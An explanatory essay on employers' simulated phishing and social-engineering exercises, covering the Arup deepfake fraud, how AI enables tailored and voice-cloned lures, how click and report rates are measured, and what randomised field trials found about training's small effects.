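# The ethics and efficacy of deceiving workers with AI-generated attack simulations

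## How simulated attacks on staff work and what AI adds

A simulated attack is a harmless imitation of a scam that an employer sends to its own staff. Typically, an employee gets an email about, say, a change to the vacation policy, clicks the link, and lands on a page explaining that the message was a test. AI software can now write a different message for every employee, call them in a copy of their manager's voice, and answer their questions.

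Whether employers are right to do this to their own staff depends largely on whether the exercises make people harder to fool, which researchers have tested in large field trials. It also depends on how the exercises affect trust at work, what kind of consent they need, and the consequences of selling realistic impersonation tools. Nearly all the trial evidence concerns ordinary emails. There is much less evidence on exercises that use AI, and a finding about a stock email on parking tickets may not hold for a phone call that imitates a familiar voice.

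### The terms, and one real attack

Social engineering is deceiving people into handing over money, access or information, rather than breaking software. Phishing is social engineering through messages sent to many people. Spear phishing is tailored to one person or group, and vishing is done by telephone or voice. A lure is the story used in a deceptive message. Deepfakes are AI-generated audio, images or video that pass for a real person.

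The fraud against Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, involved most of these. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the email concerned a secret transaction and led to a group video meeting. There the employee saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, and he recognised their faces, voices and even office backgrounds, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers. Everyone else on the call was fake. A police superintendent told reporters that the fraudsters had worked from video and audio of the real people that they found on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

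Over about a week, he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first but put his suspicions aside.

The fake video was less sophisticated than the sum suggests. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, so the employee never interacted with the people on screen. After the fake finance chief gave the instruction, the fraudsters made an excuse to end the meeting and sent further orders by instant message. Arup says nobody broke into its systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, suggests calling the attack "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

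This is awkward for anyone designing training, because the employee had the suspicion that exercises try to teach, and a screen full of familiar faces was apparently enough to overcome it.

### An exercise from start to finish

An employer's simulated attack is usually far more modest. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes one programme in detail. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation in California, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight rounds between January and October 2023.

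A simulated attack starts with the lure. The hospital used ten emails, each about an account problem, a shared document, employee benefits, a traffic ticket, or a new workplace rule such as a dress code. The click rate (the share of recipients who follow the link) was 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about the vacation policy. Because click rates vary so much, some organisations grade their lures beforehand. At a US financial technology firm studied in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), security staff rated nineteen email templates with the NIST Phish Scale, a US government method for rating how hard a phishing message is to recognise.

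A mail filter might stop these messages, so the security team next sets it to let them through. This can go wrong. In the third and fourth months at San Diego, a mistake in the settings led the mail system to quarantine nearly all the messages to one group of employees. In two early months the mail system also followed some of the links automatically, and the log counted these visits as clicks until the researchers removed them. An employer's raw click figures may therefore include visits made by its own software.

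Employees at the hospital had standing notice, meaning they knew that simulated phishing took place but not when or in what form. Each person received one email a month. The hospital's software logged whether they opened it, whether they clicked, how many seconds they then spent on the teaching page, and whether they pressed the button to mark the lesson complete. Other programmes also log reports, and the share of recipients who report the message is called the report rate. The firm in Rozema and Davis's study taught staff to use a "Report Phish" button in the mail program.

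Most employees who clicked immediately saw a training page, which told them they had fallen for a simulation and explained how to spot real attacks. This approach is called embedded training. The hospital tried four versions, combining either fixed text or questions with either general advice or advice about the email the employee had just fallen for. Those who clicked in the control group, which received the same simulated attacks but no training, saw only an error page. Employees who did not click saw neither page. The hospital did not debrief employees, meaning it did not tell them afterwards that it had deceived them, how or why. Many employees may therefore never have known that a test had taken place.

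Over the hospital's repeated rounds, 56% of its employees clicked at least once and 3.5% at least four times. Employers respond differently to repeated failures. The hospital assured its staff that the results would not affect their employment. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advises extra training for people with a high failure rate. Ho and colleagues mention an organisation that sent anyone with five or more failures in two years to an intensive course, and another that emailed staff a warning about the consequences of failing again.

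### Measuring, teaching and probing

Employers use the same fake email for three purposes that call for different designs, and they often don't say which purpose they have in mind.

Measuring a workforce's vulnerability means estimating how many people would fall for an attack. This requires comparable lures and a fair sample, but it doesn't require training employees or knowing their names. The outside researchers at San Diego worked entirely with anonymised records.

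Simulations used for teaching aim to make people better at recognising attacks, so what matters is who gets the lesson, not the sample. Embedded training reaches only those who click, about one recipient in ten in a typical round at the hospital.

Probing an organisation's defences means testing them as a whole, including whether the filter catches the message, whether somebody reports it, and how fast the security team reacts. Exempting simulated messages from the filter makes sense when the aim is to measure or teach people, but it defeats a probe, because a real attacker would have to get past the filter. An organisation can also pass a probe without everyone behaving well. Rozema and Davis describe how analysts sort the messages that users report and add the reliable ones to block lists, so that one alert employee can protect the rest. They therefore counted how often the first report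 came before the first click, which measures the organisation rather than any individual.

Official advice mixes these purposes. The HHS guidance presents simulated campaigns as the most effective way to train staff to detect phishing, a claim that later field trials do not support well. The same passage also presents them as a way to identify the employees who fail. Mixing the purposes is an ethical problem as well as a practical one, because an employer that only wants to measure doesn't need a list of names, and one that wants to teach should be uneasy about a method that leaves out most of its staff.

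### Why employers run them

The most obvious reason to simulate attacks on staff is the threat of real ones. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was the most common source of successful breaches, at 16%. Rozema and Davis point to a wave of attacks in 2022 and 2023 that cost MGM Resorts alone an estimated $100 million.

Employers also run exercises because they believe the rules call for them. UC San Diego Health ran its programme partly to comply with outside regulations. However, the most commonly cited rules call for training but not deception.

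HHS goes furthest in recommending simulations. Its guidance for medium and large healthcare organisations lists monthly phishing campaigns among its recommended channels, and suggests special simulations for higher-risk departments such as finance. A one-page summary, HHS's *Cybersecurity Workforce Training for Large Healthcare Organizations*, repeats the monthly advice. This is, in effect, a recommendation to deceive staff, though the longer text only asks organisations to "consider" running simulations at least monthly. An earlier edition, HHS's *Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices*, has a disclaimer that no law requires anyone to use the document. The legal duty comes from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which Rozema and Davis describe as requiring security awareness training.

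PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is more specific. Version 4.0.1, as reproduced in WithPCI's *12.6.3 Personnel receive security awareness training*, requires training on hiring and at least once every 12 months. Since 31 March 2025 the training must also cover phishing and social engineering. A "Good Practice" note, which WithPCI also reproduces, comes close to recommending simulated attacks. It suggests, but does not require, periodic testing to find out how many staff report phishing and social engineering attacks, whereas most employers focus on how many staff click.

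According to Rozema and Davis, ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, calls for human security controls such as awareness programmes. These programmes can include simulated attacks or consist of lectures.

Insurers' requirements are the hardest to establish. Ho and colleagues say that organisations train staff partly to satisfy insurance guidelines, but this again concerns training, not simulations. A particular policy could explicitly require simulations, so an employer would have to check its own. Unless the policy requires them, an employer who says the rules leave no choice is right about the training, but deceiving staff is the employer's own decision and needs a separate justification.

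### What AI adds

The San Diego exercises used a handful of emails for thousands of people. AI removes that limit and several others, for attackers as much as for employers.

Rozema and Davis follow the traditional division between mass phishing, which uses form emails, and spear phishing, which uses custom ones. The division existed because somebody had to read up on each target to write a custom email. A language model can take an employee's job title, recent projects and public posts, write a message for that person, and then do the same for the next. This brings the test closer to a serious attack, but if every employee gets a different lure, the click rate also reflects differences between the lures. At San Diego the choice of lure moved the click rate by up to 29 percentage points, far more than any training did.

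AI increases the scale of voice attacks most, because software can ring a whole department at once, while a human caller can ring only one employee at a time. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of targeting thousands of companies over more than a year and a half and stealing about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). It's hard to tell how much of the alleged reach came from AI. Prosecutors also say one defendant used a handwritten script when posing as a lawyer.

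AI can also clone voices and faces. SHRM's list of common deepfake methods includes putting one person's face over another's, matching a speaker's lips to a different soundtrack, and generating video from a single image. Unlike a stock email about a dress code, which involves only the recipient, an exercise that uses a clone also involves the person whose voice or face is copied, most likely a manager whom the employee trusts.

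The callers in the 2026 indictment could allegedly answer questions, which the Arup film could not. They are accused of holding phone or video calls in which AI mimicked the chief executive's voice and sometimes the face. Language models can now supply the words too, so no human needs to be on the line. A fake email test depends on one click, and the log shows little more than whether the employee clicked. In a simulated call, the caller can reassure, press and adapt for several minutes, and if the employer records the call, it also has a record of what the employee said under pressure.

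Finally, an attack can use several channels that seem to confirm one another. Beazley's *Social engineering fraud*, an insurer's explainer, describes a single attack that combines an urgent email, a cloned voice message and a deepfake video call. At the Italian bank Fideuram, a lawyer's cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp identity reportedly helped to trigger $108 million in transfers. When IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) appeared, the bank had not recovered about €36 million of that money. An employer can build an exercise the same way, with an email in the morning and a call in the afternoon.

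This may weaken some of the usual advice. In 2024 the Hong Kong government suggested asking the person on screen to turn their head, testing them with questions, and confirming requests for money by phone. Head movements and questions expose a recording, but a fake that responds in real time may get past both. The phone call is more reliable if the employee dials a number they already had. This is second-channel verification, which means checking a request through a separate route that is already known, such as a number in the staff directory. HHS likewise tells staff to use known contact details, not those in the message. Attackers who use several channels can supply a fake second channel. In the scheme that US prosecutors describe, the fake chief executive told employees to contact a lawyer at a major firm, but the lawyer was also fake.

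## What resistance to social engineering means and how it is measured

Resistance to social engineering is the probability that an attack fails to get what the attacker wants once the message or call has reached its target. It depends on the attack, since a payroll clerk may ignore every fake parcel notice and still fall for a request to change a colleague's bank details. It also depends on whether the target is a person or a company, because a company can withstand an attack that fools several of its staff.

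Employers can't observe this probability directly, since they don't know how many real attacks arrived or who read them. Instead, they send simulated attacks and count several kinds of response.

Organisations usually measure resistance to phishing by counting clicks. *Phishing your staff*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that 88% of organisations measure click rates. Clicks are easy to log, but a click rate counts everyone who did nothing as a success. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated emails that a large research university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% and reported 5.62%, so at least four emails in five produced neither response. In the campaigns that tracked opening, the software recorded only 35% of the emails as opened, and someone who never opened an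 email hasn't resisted it.

A click usually leads to a fake login page, where many people stop without entering a password. At the university, 2.99% of recipients entered a password in the campaigns that tracked this. The security vendor Fortra's *2025 phishing simulation benchmark report* (2025) gives a click rate of 5.42% and a password entry rate of 1.99%. *Phake phishing*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, reports that even the password count can be too high, because some staff deliberately type false passwords, sometimes as insults to the supposed attacker, and the log may record them as victims.

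Reporting is a different kind of resistance because it lets the security team protect other people, for instance by removing copies of the message from their inboxes. Sophos therefore judges its own exercises by how many people report and how fast. But an employee who reported every email would have a perfect report rate. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that staff at a large bank had reported. Of these, 34.8% were harmless and 26.1% malicious, and simulations made up much of the rest. The study also found signs that training and simulations increased the reporting of harmless mail. The bank's system moves each reported email to the bin, so employees have to retrieve any that are genuine.

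A report must also come early enough to protect colleagues. Rozema and Davis counted how often the first report came before the first click and measured the head start this gave the security team. When the report came first, the median head start was about 30 minutes, which they take to mean that the response would have to be automatic. The median time to click is 21 seconds, and the median time to enter data is another 28, according to Verizon figures quoted in KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025). A report can therefore do little for people already reading the message, but it can protect those who haven't opened it.

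Finally, an employee can refuse to make a fraudulent payment. The Arup fraud succeeded because an employee paid, and a test that logs clicks on a link cannot measure whether employees would refuse. A better test would send a simulated payment request and count how many employees check it through a second channel before agreeing to pay.

### Measures that move apart

A programme can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking in one round, and seeing the training page that followed, made an employee about 7.1 percentage points more likely to click in the next round and about 0.8 points more likely to report without clicking. Both likelihoods could rise because most employees neither click nor report.

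In September 2026 the trade press covered an analysis by Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations, of 2.47 million simulated attacks. In *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, Townsend (2026) summarises the analysis as a case for organisations to measure password leaks and reports, not just clicks. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* reports that the 2,473,158 simulations went to 1,288 organisations, but that the findings cover only the 648 with a complete 12-month record, which had 123,692 users. The comparison over time uses 354,962 simulations, about a seventh of the total, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*.

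Pistachio found that 1.57% of users gave away their password in their first simulation. Clicks and password leaks then rose until about the sixth month, when half the tests were hard. From then to the twelfth month, clicks fell by 27%, leaks by 41% and reports by 19%. Pistachio stresses that by the end, users reported suspicious emails nearly twice as often as they clicked on them. That ratio can be misleading. After the sixth month, security teams were getting fewer reports, and the ratio improved only because clicks fell even faster.

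The stages also don't follow the same people. The average user received 3.5 simulations at six months but 2.8 at twelve. If Pistachio counts the people who did something at least once in a stage, fewer tests could account for most of the fall in reports and much of the fall in clicks. Without an untrained comparison group, we can't tell from these figures whether the programme made anyone safer. They do support the narrower advice to record clicks, password entries and reports separately, since the three changed by quite different amounts.

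### Why a falling click rate proves little

The easiest way to lower a click rate is to send emails that are easier to recognise as fake, since the choice of lure matters as much elsewhere as it did at San Diego. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) sent 31 different emails to more than 1,300 employees of a European holding company. The share who fell for them ranged from 0% for a parcel notice to 36% for a notification from a project-tracking tool. An employer who sent the second email in January and the first in December would see a large drop in clicks even if its employees had become no better at spotting attacks. Rozema and Davis warn that organisations with a target click rate, such as 2%, may reach it by choosing lures that look nothing like a serious attack.

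If an employer reuses a few test templates, staff also learn to recognise those templates, which doesn't necessarily help them with an unfamiliar message.

Staff turnover can also change the click rate. Suppose that 10 of 100 employees click on every test and the other 90 never do. If five of the clickers leave and the employer tracks only those who remain, the click rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, though nobody has learned anything. New hires can push the rate up.

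The time of year can also affect how resistant employees appear. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, the share of employees who fell for the simulated emails dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August. They credit continuous simulations and mandatory training with halving the rate within six months. But the company makes most of its staff take leave in July and August, and the study describes no untrained group, so it can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of staff being away.

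### Rating how hard a lure is

One remedy is to rate the difficulty of each email. NIST, the US standards institute, lists click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% in a presentation on its phishing research, and its Phish Scale is meant to put such numbers in context. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes a method that combines two ratings.

The first rating counts the visible cues that might reveal that an email is phishing. The 23 kinds of cue cover language, visual design, errors such as bad spelling, technical signs such as a link that hides its true address, and common tactics such as posing as a supervisor. The rater counts every instance, so three spelling mistakes count as three cues. Up to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many".

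The second rating measures how well the story fits the recipients' work, which the guide calls premise alignment. The rater gives an even number from 0 to 8 to each of five elements:

- whether the email imitates a workplace process
- whether it is relevant to the recipients' jobs
- whether it fits with current events
- whether people would worry about the consequences of not clicking
- how much training or warning they have already had

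The rating is the sum of the first four minus the fifth, so it runs from -8 to 32. A rating of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 medium, and 18 or more strong. The guide then combines the two results:

| | Strong fit | Medium fit | Weak fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
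| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

The scale has some predictive value. At the fintech firm, click rates were 7.0% for the emails rated easy and 15.0% for the hard ones. But because the scale subtracts prior training, it is hard to use for evaluating that training. For staff with little training (a score of 2), an email with 10 cues whose first four elements add up to 20 has a fit of 18 and is rated very difficult. After a year of intensive training (a score of 8), the fit is 12 and the same email is rated only moderately difficult. An employer who compared click rates on "moderately difficult" emails before and after the training would be comparing different sets of emails. The simplest fix is to hold the training score constant.

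AI may cause a more serious problem for the scale. Rozema and Davis question whether it remains relevant for AI-written messages, which lack the traditional flaws. If the story is also tailored to each recipient, nearly every email could be rated "very difficult", and the scale would no longer distinguish between them. It also has no obvious equivalent for a phone call in a cloned voice, which has no links or logos to inspect.

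### What a control group adds

Rating lures corrects only for differences between lures, so employers also need a control group, tested at the same time as the trained staff, to control for other influences on click rates. If the click rate falls from 10% to 6% among trained staff and from 10% to 7% in the control group, the training accounts for only one of the four percentage points. Employers must assign people to the groups at random, since departments that volunteer for training probably differ from those that don't.

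Embedded training makes the comparison especially misleading because it reaches only those who click, and they were more prone to click to begin with. At the university, 20% of those who clicked in one round clicked again in the next, against 9% of those who hadn't. A vendor could present the same result as a success, because 80% of the people who saw the lesson passed the next test, and a critic could point out that they were still twice as likely to click as everyone else, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the lesson. When Hydari and colleagues adjusted statistically for the clickers' prior tendency, the gap of about 11 points shrank to somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1. Random assignment would have been a more direct way to measure the effect.

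Because the control group also receives the tests, comparing the groups measures the effect of the lesson but not of the tests. To measure the effect of the tests, an employer would have to leave some staff untested until a final exercise. The groups also have to be large. By the standard formula, an employer who wants a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8.3% in a single round needs about 4,500 people in each group. A firm with 500 employees can't learn much from its own figures about an effect of that size.

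### The "phish-prone percentage"

KnowBe4, a large American vendor of security training, publishes the best-known before-and-after figure, the "phish-prone percentage". This is the share of employees who click on, open or otherwise engage with a simulated phishing email. In the latest edition, which draws on 42 million simulations at 64,000 organisations, the average is 33.2% before training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year.

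This is a fall of 29 percentage points (the absolute reduction), or 87% of the starting figure (the relative reduction). KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), a summary on the company's blog, gives the 87%. KnowBe4's press release from the same day (2026) gives 79%, which matches the fall from 20.1% to 4.2%, so it seems to measure from the end of the first three months of training. Relative figures are hard to interpret without the rates behind them. Keepnet, another vendor, cites Verizon data in which people failed phone-based simulations about 40% more often than email ones, but the median click rates were about 2% for phone and 1.4% for email, a difference of 0.6 points.

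KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2022) describes the method more fully, and parts of that method favour a large drop. The "before" figure counts people who failed any test before completing training, while the "after" figure uses only the last test of people who completed training at least a year earlier. Someone with a constant 10% chance of clicking has a 27% chance of failing at least one of three early tests but a 10% chance of failing the last one, so the measure would show a 63% fall without any learning. The 2025 edition describes a single initial simulation instead, so this problem may no longer apply. But the "after" figure still excludes people who left during the year, and the 2025 description of the method includes neither a control group nor any rating of the lures.

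The 2022 edition also describes phish-prone employees as people who might transfer company funds to a criminal, although it counts only clicks and opened attachments. KnowBe4's figures do support the claim that people who have been in its programme for a year click on its simulated emails far less often than newcomers do. Some of that difference may well be due to learning, but the figures can't show how much, or whether the learning would help against an unfamiliar attack.

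### When one click is enough

How much a lower click rate protects an organization depends on how many clicks the attacker needs. Suppose one is enough, and a phishing email reaches 20 people who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, a relative reduction of 17%, the chance of at least one click is still about 82%. At KnowBe4's 4.2% it would be 58%, but with 200 recipients at least one click is practically certain even at that rate.

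This calculation assumes independence, meaning that knowing whether one person clicks doesn't change the probability that another does. But colleagues warn each other and share circumstances. If everyone is expecting such an email on half of all days, and each person then clicks with a probability of 19% but only 1% on other days, the average is still 10%. The chance of at least one click, however, falls from 88% to about 58%.

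McKerchar describes attacks that infect a computer with a click alone as exceptionally rare. The attacker usually also needs somebody to type a password or run a file. If 3% of recipients enter a password, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is about 46%. One password can be enough if it alone opens the account, especially if the account has wide access. It isn't enough if logging in also requires a hardware security key, which a fake website can't copy.

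The same is true of payments. If two people must approve a transfer and each would fall for a fake request 10% of the time, both would fall for it only 1% of the time, provided they judge it independently. Two approvers in the same fake video meeting are not judging independently, so the second one needs to check the request through a separate channel.

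## What field trials of simulated phishing found

Trials with a control group have found that training has small effects. Trained employees' click rates were usually lower than the control group's by less than three percentage points, but in one of the largest trials they were higher. Studies without a control group report much bigger improvements. All of these studies, with or without a control group, used ordinary emails.

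### The early case and the first doubt

Embedded training goes back to a 2007 paper by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues. Ho and colleagues trace the idea to the principles from learning science that people learn by doing and that feedback helps most right after a mistake. The recipient of a fake phishing email makes a real decision and, if it is wrong, sees the lesson seconds later.

In early research, Kumaraguru's team found that embedded training worked better than ordinary security notices, and that a comic strip worked better than plain text. But Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, point out that the participants were student volunteers, recruited through flyers, who imagined what they would do with each message.

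In 2005 New York State sent a fake phishing email to nearly 10,000 of its employees. Of these, 17% clicked and 15% began to enter personal information. Those who clicked got a reprimand and a message about the dangers of phishing. Two months later 14% clicked on a second fake email, but only 8% entered anything. The trial had no control group, so the fall might only mean that the second email was less convincing.

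Caputo and colleagues tested Kumaraguru's method on people at work. In 2011 they sent three fake emails, roughly three months apart, to 1,359 people at a medium-sized organisation based in Washington, DC, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups saw a training page if they clicked. The pages differed only in whether they stressed avoiding harm or causing it, and whether that harm was to the reader or to coworkers. The control group saw a short notice that the email was fake, with no advice.

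The first email, about changes to a timecard, fooled 60% of recipients. Among those who clicked on it, 34% of the trained employees and 36% of the control group also clicked on the second email. The wording of the training page made no measurable difference. Only 173 people in the control group had clicked the first time, so the usual margin of error runs from a fall in the click rate of about ten percentage points to a rise of about five. The trial can't show that embedded training is useless, but it is evidence against a large benefit.

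One likely reason is that people didn't read the page. In the third round, the typical employee who clicked kept it open for about half a minute, but colleagues the researchers timed needed more than a minute to read it all. Some employees thought the page was part of the attack and closed it immediately. One told the help desk they had shut down the browser with Task Manager.

Clicking was also a fairly stable habit. Regardless of the training they received, 11% of the employees clicked on all three emails and 22% clicked on none.

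### A trial in which trained staff clicked more

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, report a trial about ten times as large. Their partner, a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services, picked 14,733 of them at random and sent each one eight fake emails between July 2019 and October 2020. Half of these employees saw a training page if they fell for an email, for instance by entering a password, and the other half saw no page. The page explained what had happened, pointed out the clues in the email, and offered a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it.

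Each half received nearly 59,000 emails. The half with training clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1%), and the half without clicked 3,087 times (about 5.2%). The trained half also entered passwords or enabled the hidden code in an attachment more often, which is more serious than clicking (2,730 cases against 2,155). These differences are small in percentage points, but with so many emails they are too large to be due to chance.

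One possible reason the training made people do worse is that it reassured them. After the trial, Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and received 151 complete answers. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had stopped a real attack. This evidence is thin because it rests on a few dozen people at most. The untrained half may also have been affected. Employees who typed a password into a strange website and then heard nothing could have kept worrying, while those who saw the training page learned that it had only been a test.

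Hydari and colleagues similarly estimated that university staff who clicked once became more likely to click again, though the estimate does not come from a randomised trial.

Lain's trial also tested a different defence, a warning banner at the top of the fake emails. The third of the participants who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times. A short banner cut this to 1,427 and a more detailed one to 1,289, but the difference between the two banners was not significant. Both cut clicks by about two-thirds, while training raised them. These figures may slightly overstate the banners' effect, because the company put banners only on its simulated emails, and some employees could have learned that a banner meant a test.

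### The San Diego trial

The trial at UC San Diego Health is the most informative so far, because it had a large control group and recorded what people did on the training page. The hospital randomly assigned its employees to five groups of about 3,950 each. Four groups got different versions of the training page, and the fifth was the control. The hospital also divided each group into four tracks that received the emails in different orders. In any month, some people in every group got the same email, so the researchers could compare how the groups responded to it.

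Across the ten emails, the control group clicked 13.8% of the time on average, and the four trained groups between 11.9% and 12.2%. The mean gain from training was 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a plausible range of 5% to 14%. The effect is real, but small next to the differences between emails:

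| Subject of the email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.4–7.5% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 8.5–9.4% |
| DocuSign request | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
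| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the email about a fake login problem by about two-thirds, but hardly anyone fell for that email even without training. It had almost no effect on clicks on the vacation policy email, which was the most successful of the ten and therefore the one an attacker would choose if able to.

The hospital's annual security course did no better. Every employee has to take it, and it consists of KnowBe4 videos and quizzes that focus heavily on social engineering. Ho and colleagues did not find that employees who had taken it recently clicked less, as they should have if the course worked and then wore off. Even employees who were overdue, having last taken it over a year earlier, clicked about as often as those who had taken it within the past month.

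This argument has a gap. Everyone at the hospital had to take the course, so there was no untrained group, and a course with a permanent effect would produce the same flat line. But a permanent effect seems unlikely, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level within four or five months.

#### Why the embedded lessons did so little

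Only people who clicked received a lesson, but many of the others clicked in later tests. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. Hundreds of people clicked on the eighth fake email after avoiding the first seven. A single test is therefore a poor way to find out who needs training.

Most employees who were shown a lesson spent little time on it. Depending on the version, people closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions. More than half of all sessions ended within 10 seconds, and over three-quarters within a minute. Only 24% ended with the employee pressing the button to mark the lesson complete. The trained groups received roughly 120,000 fake emails, which led to 15,332 lessons, of which people finished about 3,700, or about one for every 30 emails.

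Ho and colleagues think employees leave lessons unfinished because they regard security as secondary to whatever they were doing when the page appeared. This would also explain why results looked so much better in laboratory studies, in one of which volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. Boredom from repetition doesn't seem to be the cause, since people finished 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones.

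#### The people who finished

The most encouraging result in the trial came from interactive training, which asked employees questions about an email. Among employees given this training, those who finished at least one lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking in later simulations than those who finished none. If the lessons caused the difference, persuading everyone to finish might be worthwhile for an employer.

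But employees chose whether to finish. Those who worked through a security quiz they could have closed were probably more careful than average and might have clicked less anyway. Random assignment to the five groups does not remove this selection effect, because employees made that choice after they were assigned.

People who finished the static lessons, which had only text to read, did no better than people who abandoned them. Ho and colleagues argue that if carefulness alone explained the 19%, careful people should have done better with these lessons too. This is a reasonable argument, but finishing a static lesson required only scrolling down and pressing a button, whereas finishing an interactive one required answering every question. For the general versions, people completed 33% of static sessions and 16% of interactive ones. So the people who finished interactive lessons were probably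 more conscientious than those who finished static ones.

By contrast, each additional static lesson a person had finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking again. Ho and colleagues adjusted for earlier failures, but only people who keep clicking can finish several lessons, so this association too may reflect the kind of people who finished them rather than an effect of the training. They leave the question open. Settling it would take a trial that randomly required some clickers to finish the lesson.

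### Compulsory training before the test

If embedded training fails because people skip it, compulsory training for everyone should do better. The trial by Rozema and Davis at a US financial technology firm comes close to testing this. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the firm gave 6,023 employees video lectures and a quiz, and 6,026 others the same lectures plus interactive exercises in spotting phishing. A control group of 462 was not trained until the study ended. Within three months of the training, everyone in the three groups received one simulated phishing email.

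| | Control group | Lectures | Lectures and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 9.8% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Report rate | 8.9% | 9.5% | 9.9% |

Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant. The choice of email mattered much more, as it did at San Diego. People clicked on the hard emails about twice as often as on the easy ones.

The weak point is the small control group. The firm left only 462 people untrained because it needed most of its employees to complete their annual training on time. The margin of error on the difference in click rates is therefore nearly three percentage points either way, so a benefit as large as San Diego's 1.7 points could have gone unnoticed. The comparison between the two kinds of training is much more reliable, because each group had about 6,000 people, and it indicates that the exercises added almost no benefit to the lectures.

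Training may have helped staff with hard emails. The gap between trained and untrained staff was nine to ten points more favourable to training on these than on easier emails, where training seemed, if anything, to increase clicking. Rozema and Davis treat this interaction as not significant overall, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. But if the firm spread the emails evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard one, so the pattern needs testing in a larger trial before anyone relies on it.

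In an earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) were much more positive. Under the line "Training has an impact!", they said that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% compared with the control group among about 4,000 employees of a US fintech firm, and they recommended it. In the full trial, the equivalent rise was from 8.9% to 9.9%, a relative increase of 11% that may have been due to chance. If the control group made up the same small share of the early sample, it had only about 150 people, so a few extra reports would have changed the 37% figure considerably.

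### The more favourable studies

The largest improvement was at an Israeli financial institution with nearly 5,000 employees. *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) covers three rounds of simulated phishing there between July 2021 and January 2022. The click rate fell from 25% to 13% and then to 7%, while the report rate rose from 8% to 13% and then to 18%.

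The emails changed from round to round, however. In the first round, about two-thirds of the employees received a message that used their name and appealed to their interests, such as a choice of holiday gifts (30% clicked) or new parking arrangements (35%). In the third round, only about a third received a personalised message, about renewing a Covid pass (12%). The rest received general offers, such as cheap ice cream, and fewer than 5% of them clicked. If the third round had contained as many personalised emails as the first, its click rate would have been about 9.5% instead of 7%, so having fewer personalised emails explains a small part of the fall. Much of the rest could be due to what the emails were about, since a choice of holiday gifts is more tempting than a Covid pass.

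Hillman and colleagues varied the timing and wording of the training in groups of 76 and 218 people. Sending it two, seven or fourteen days before the test made little difference. They call the study a controlled experiment, but every group received training at some point, so they can't tell how the click rate would have changed without it. The rise in reporting is harder to attribute to weaker emails, because in the last round the Covid pass message drew both the most clicks and the most reports.

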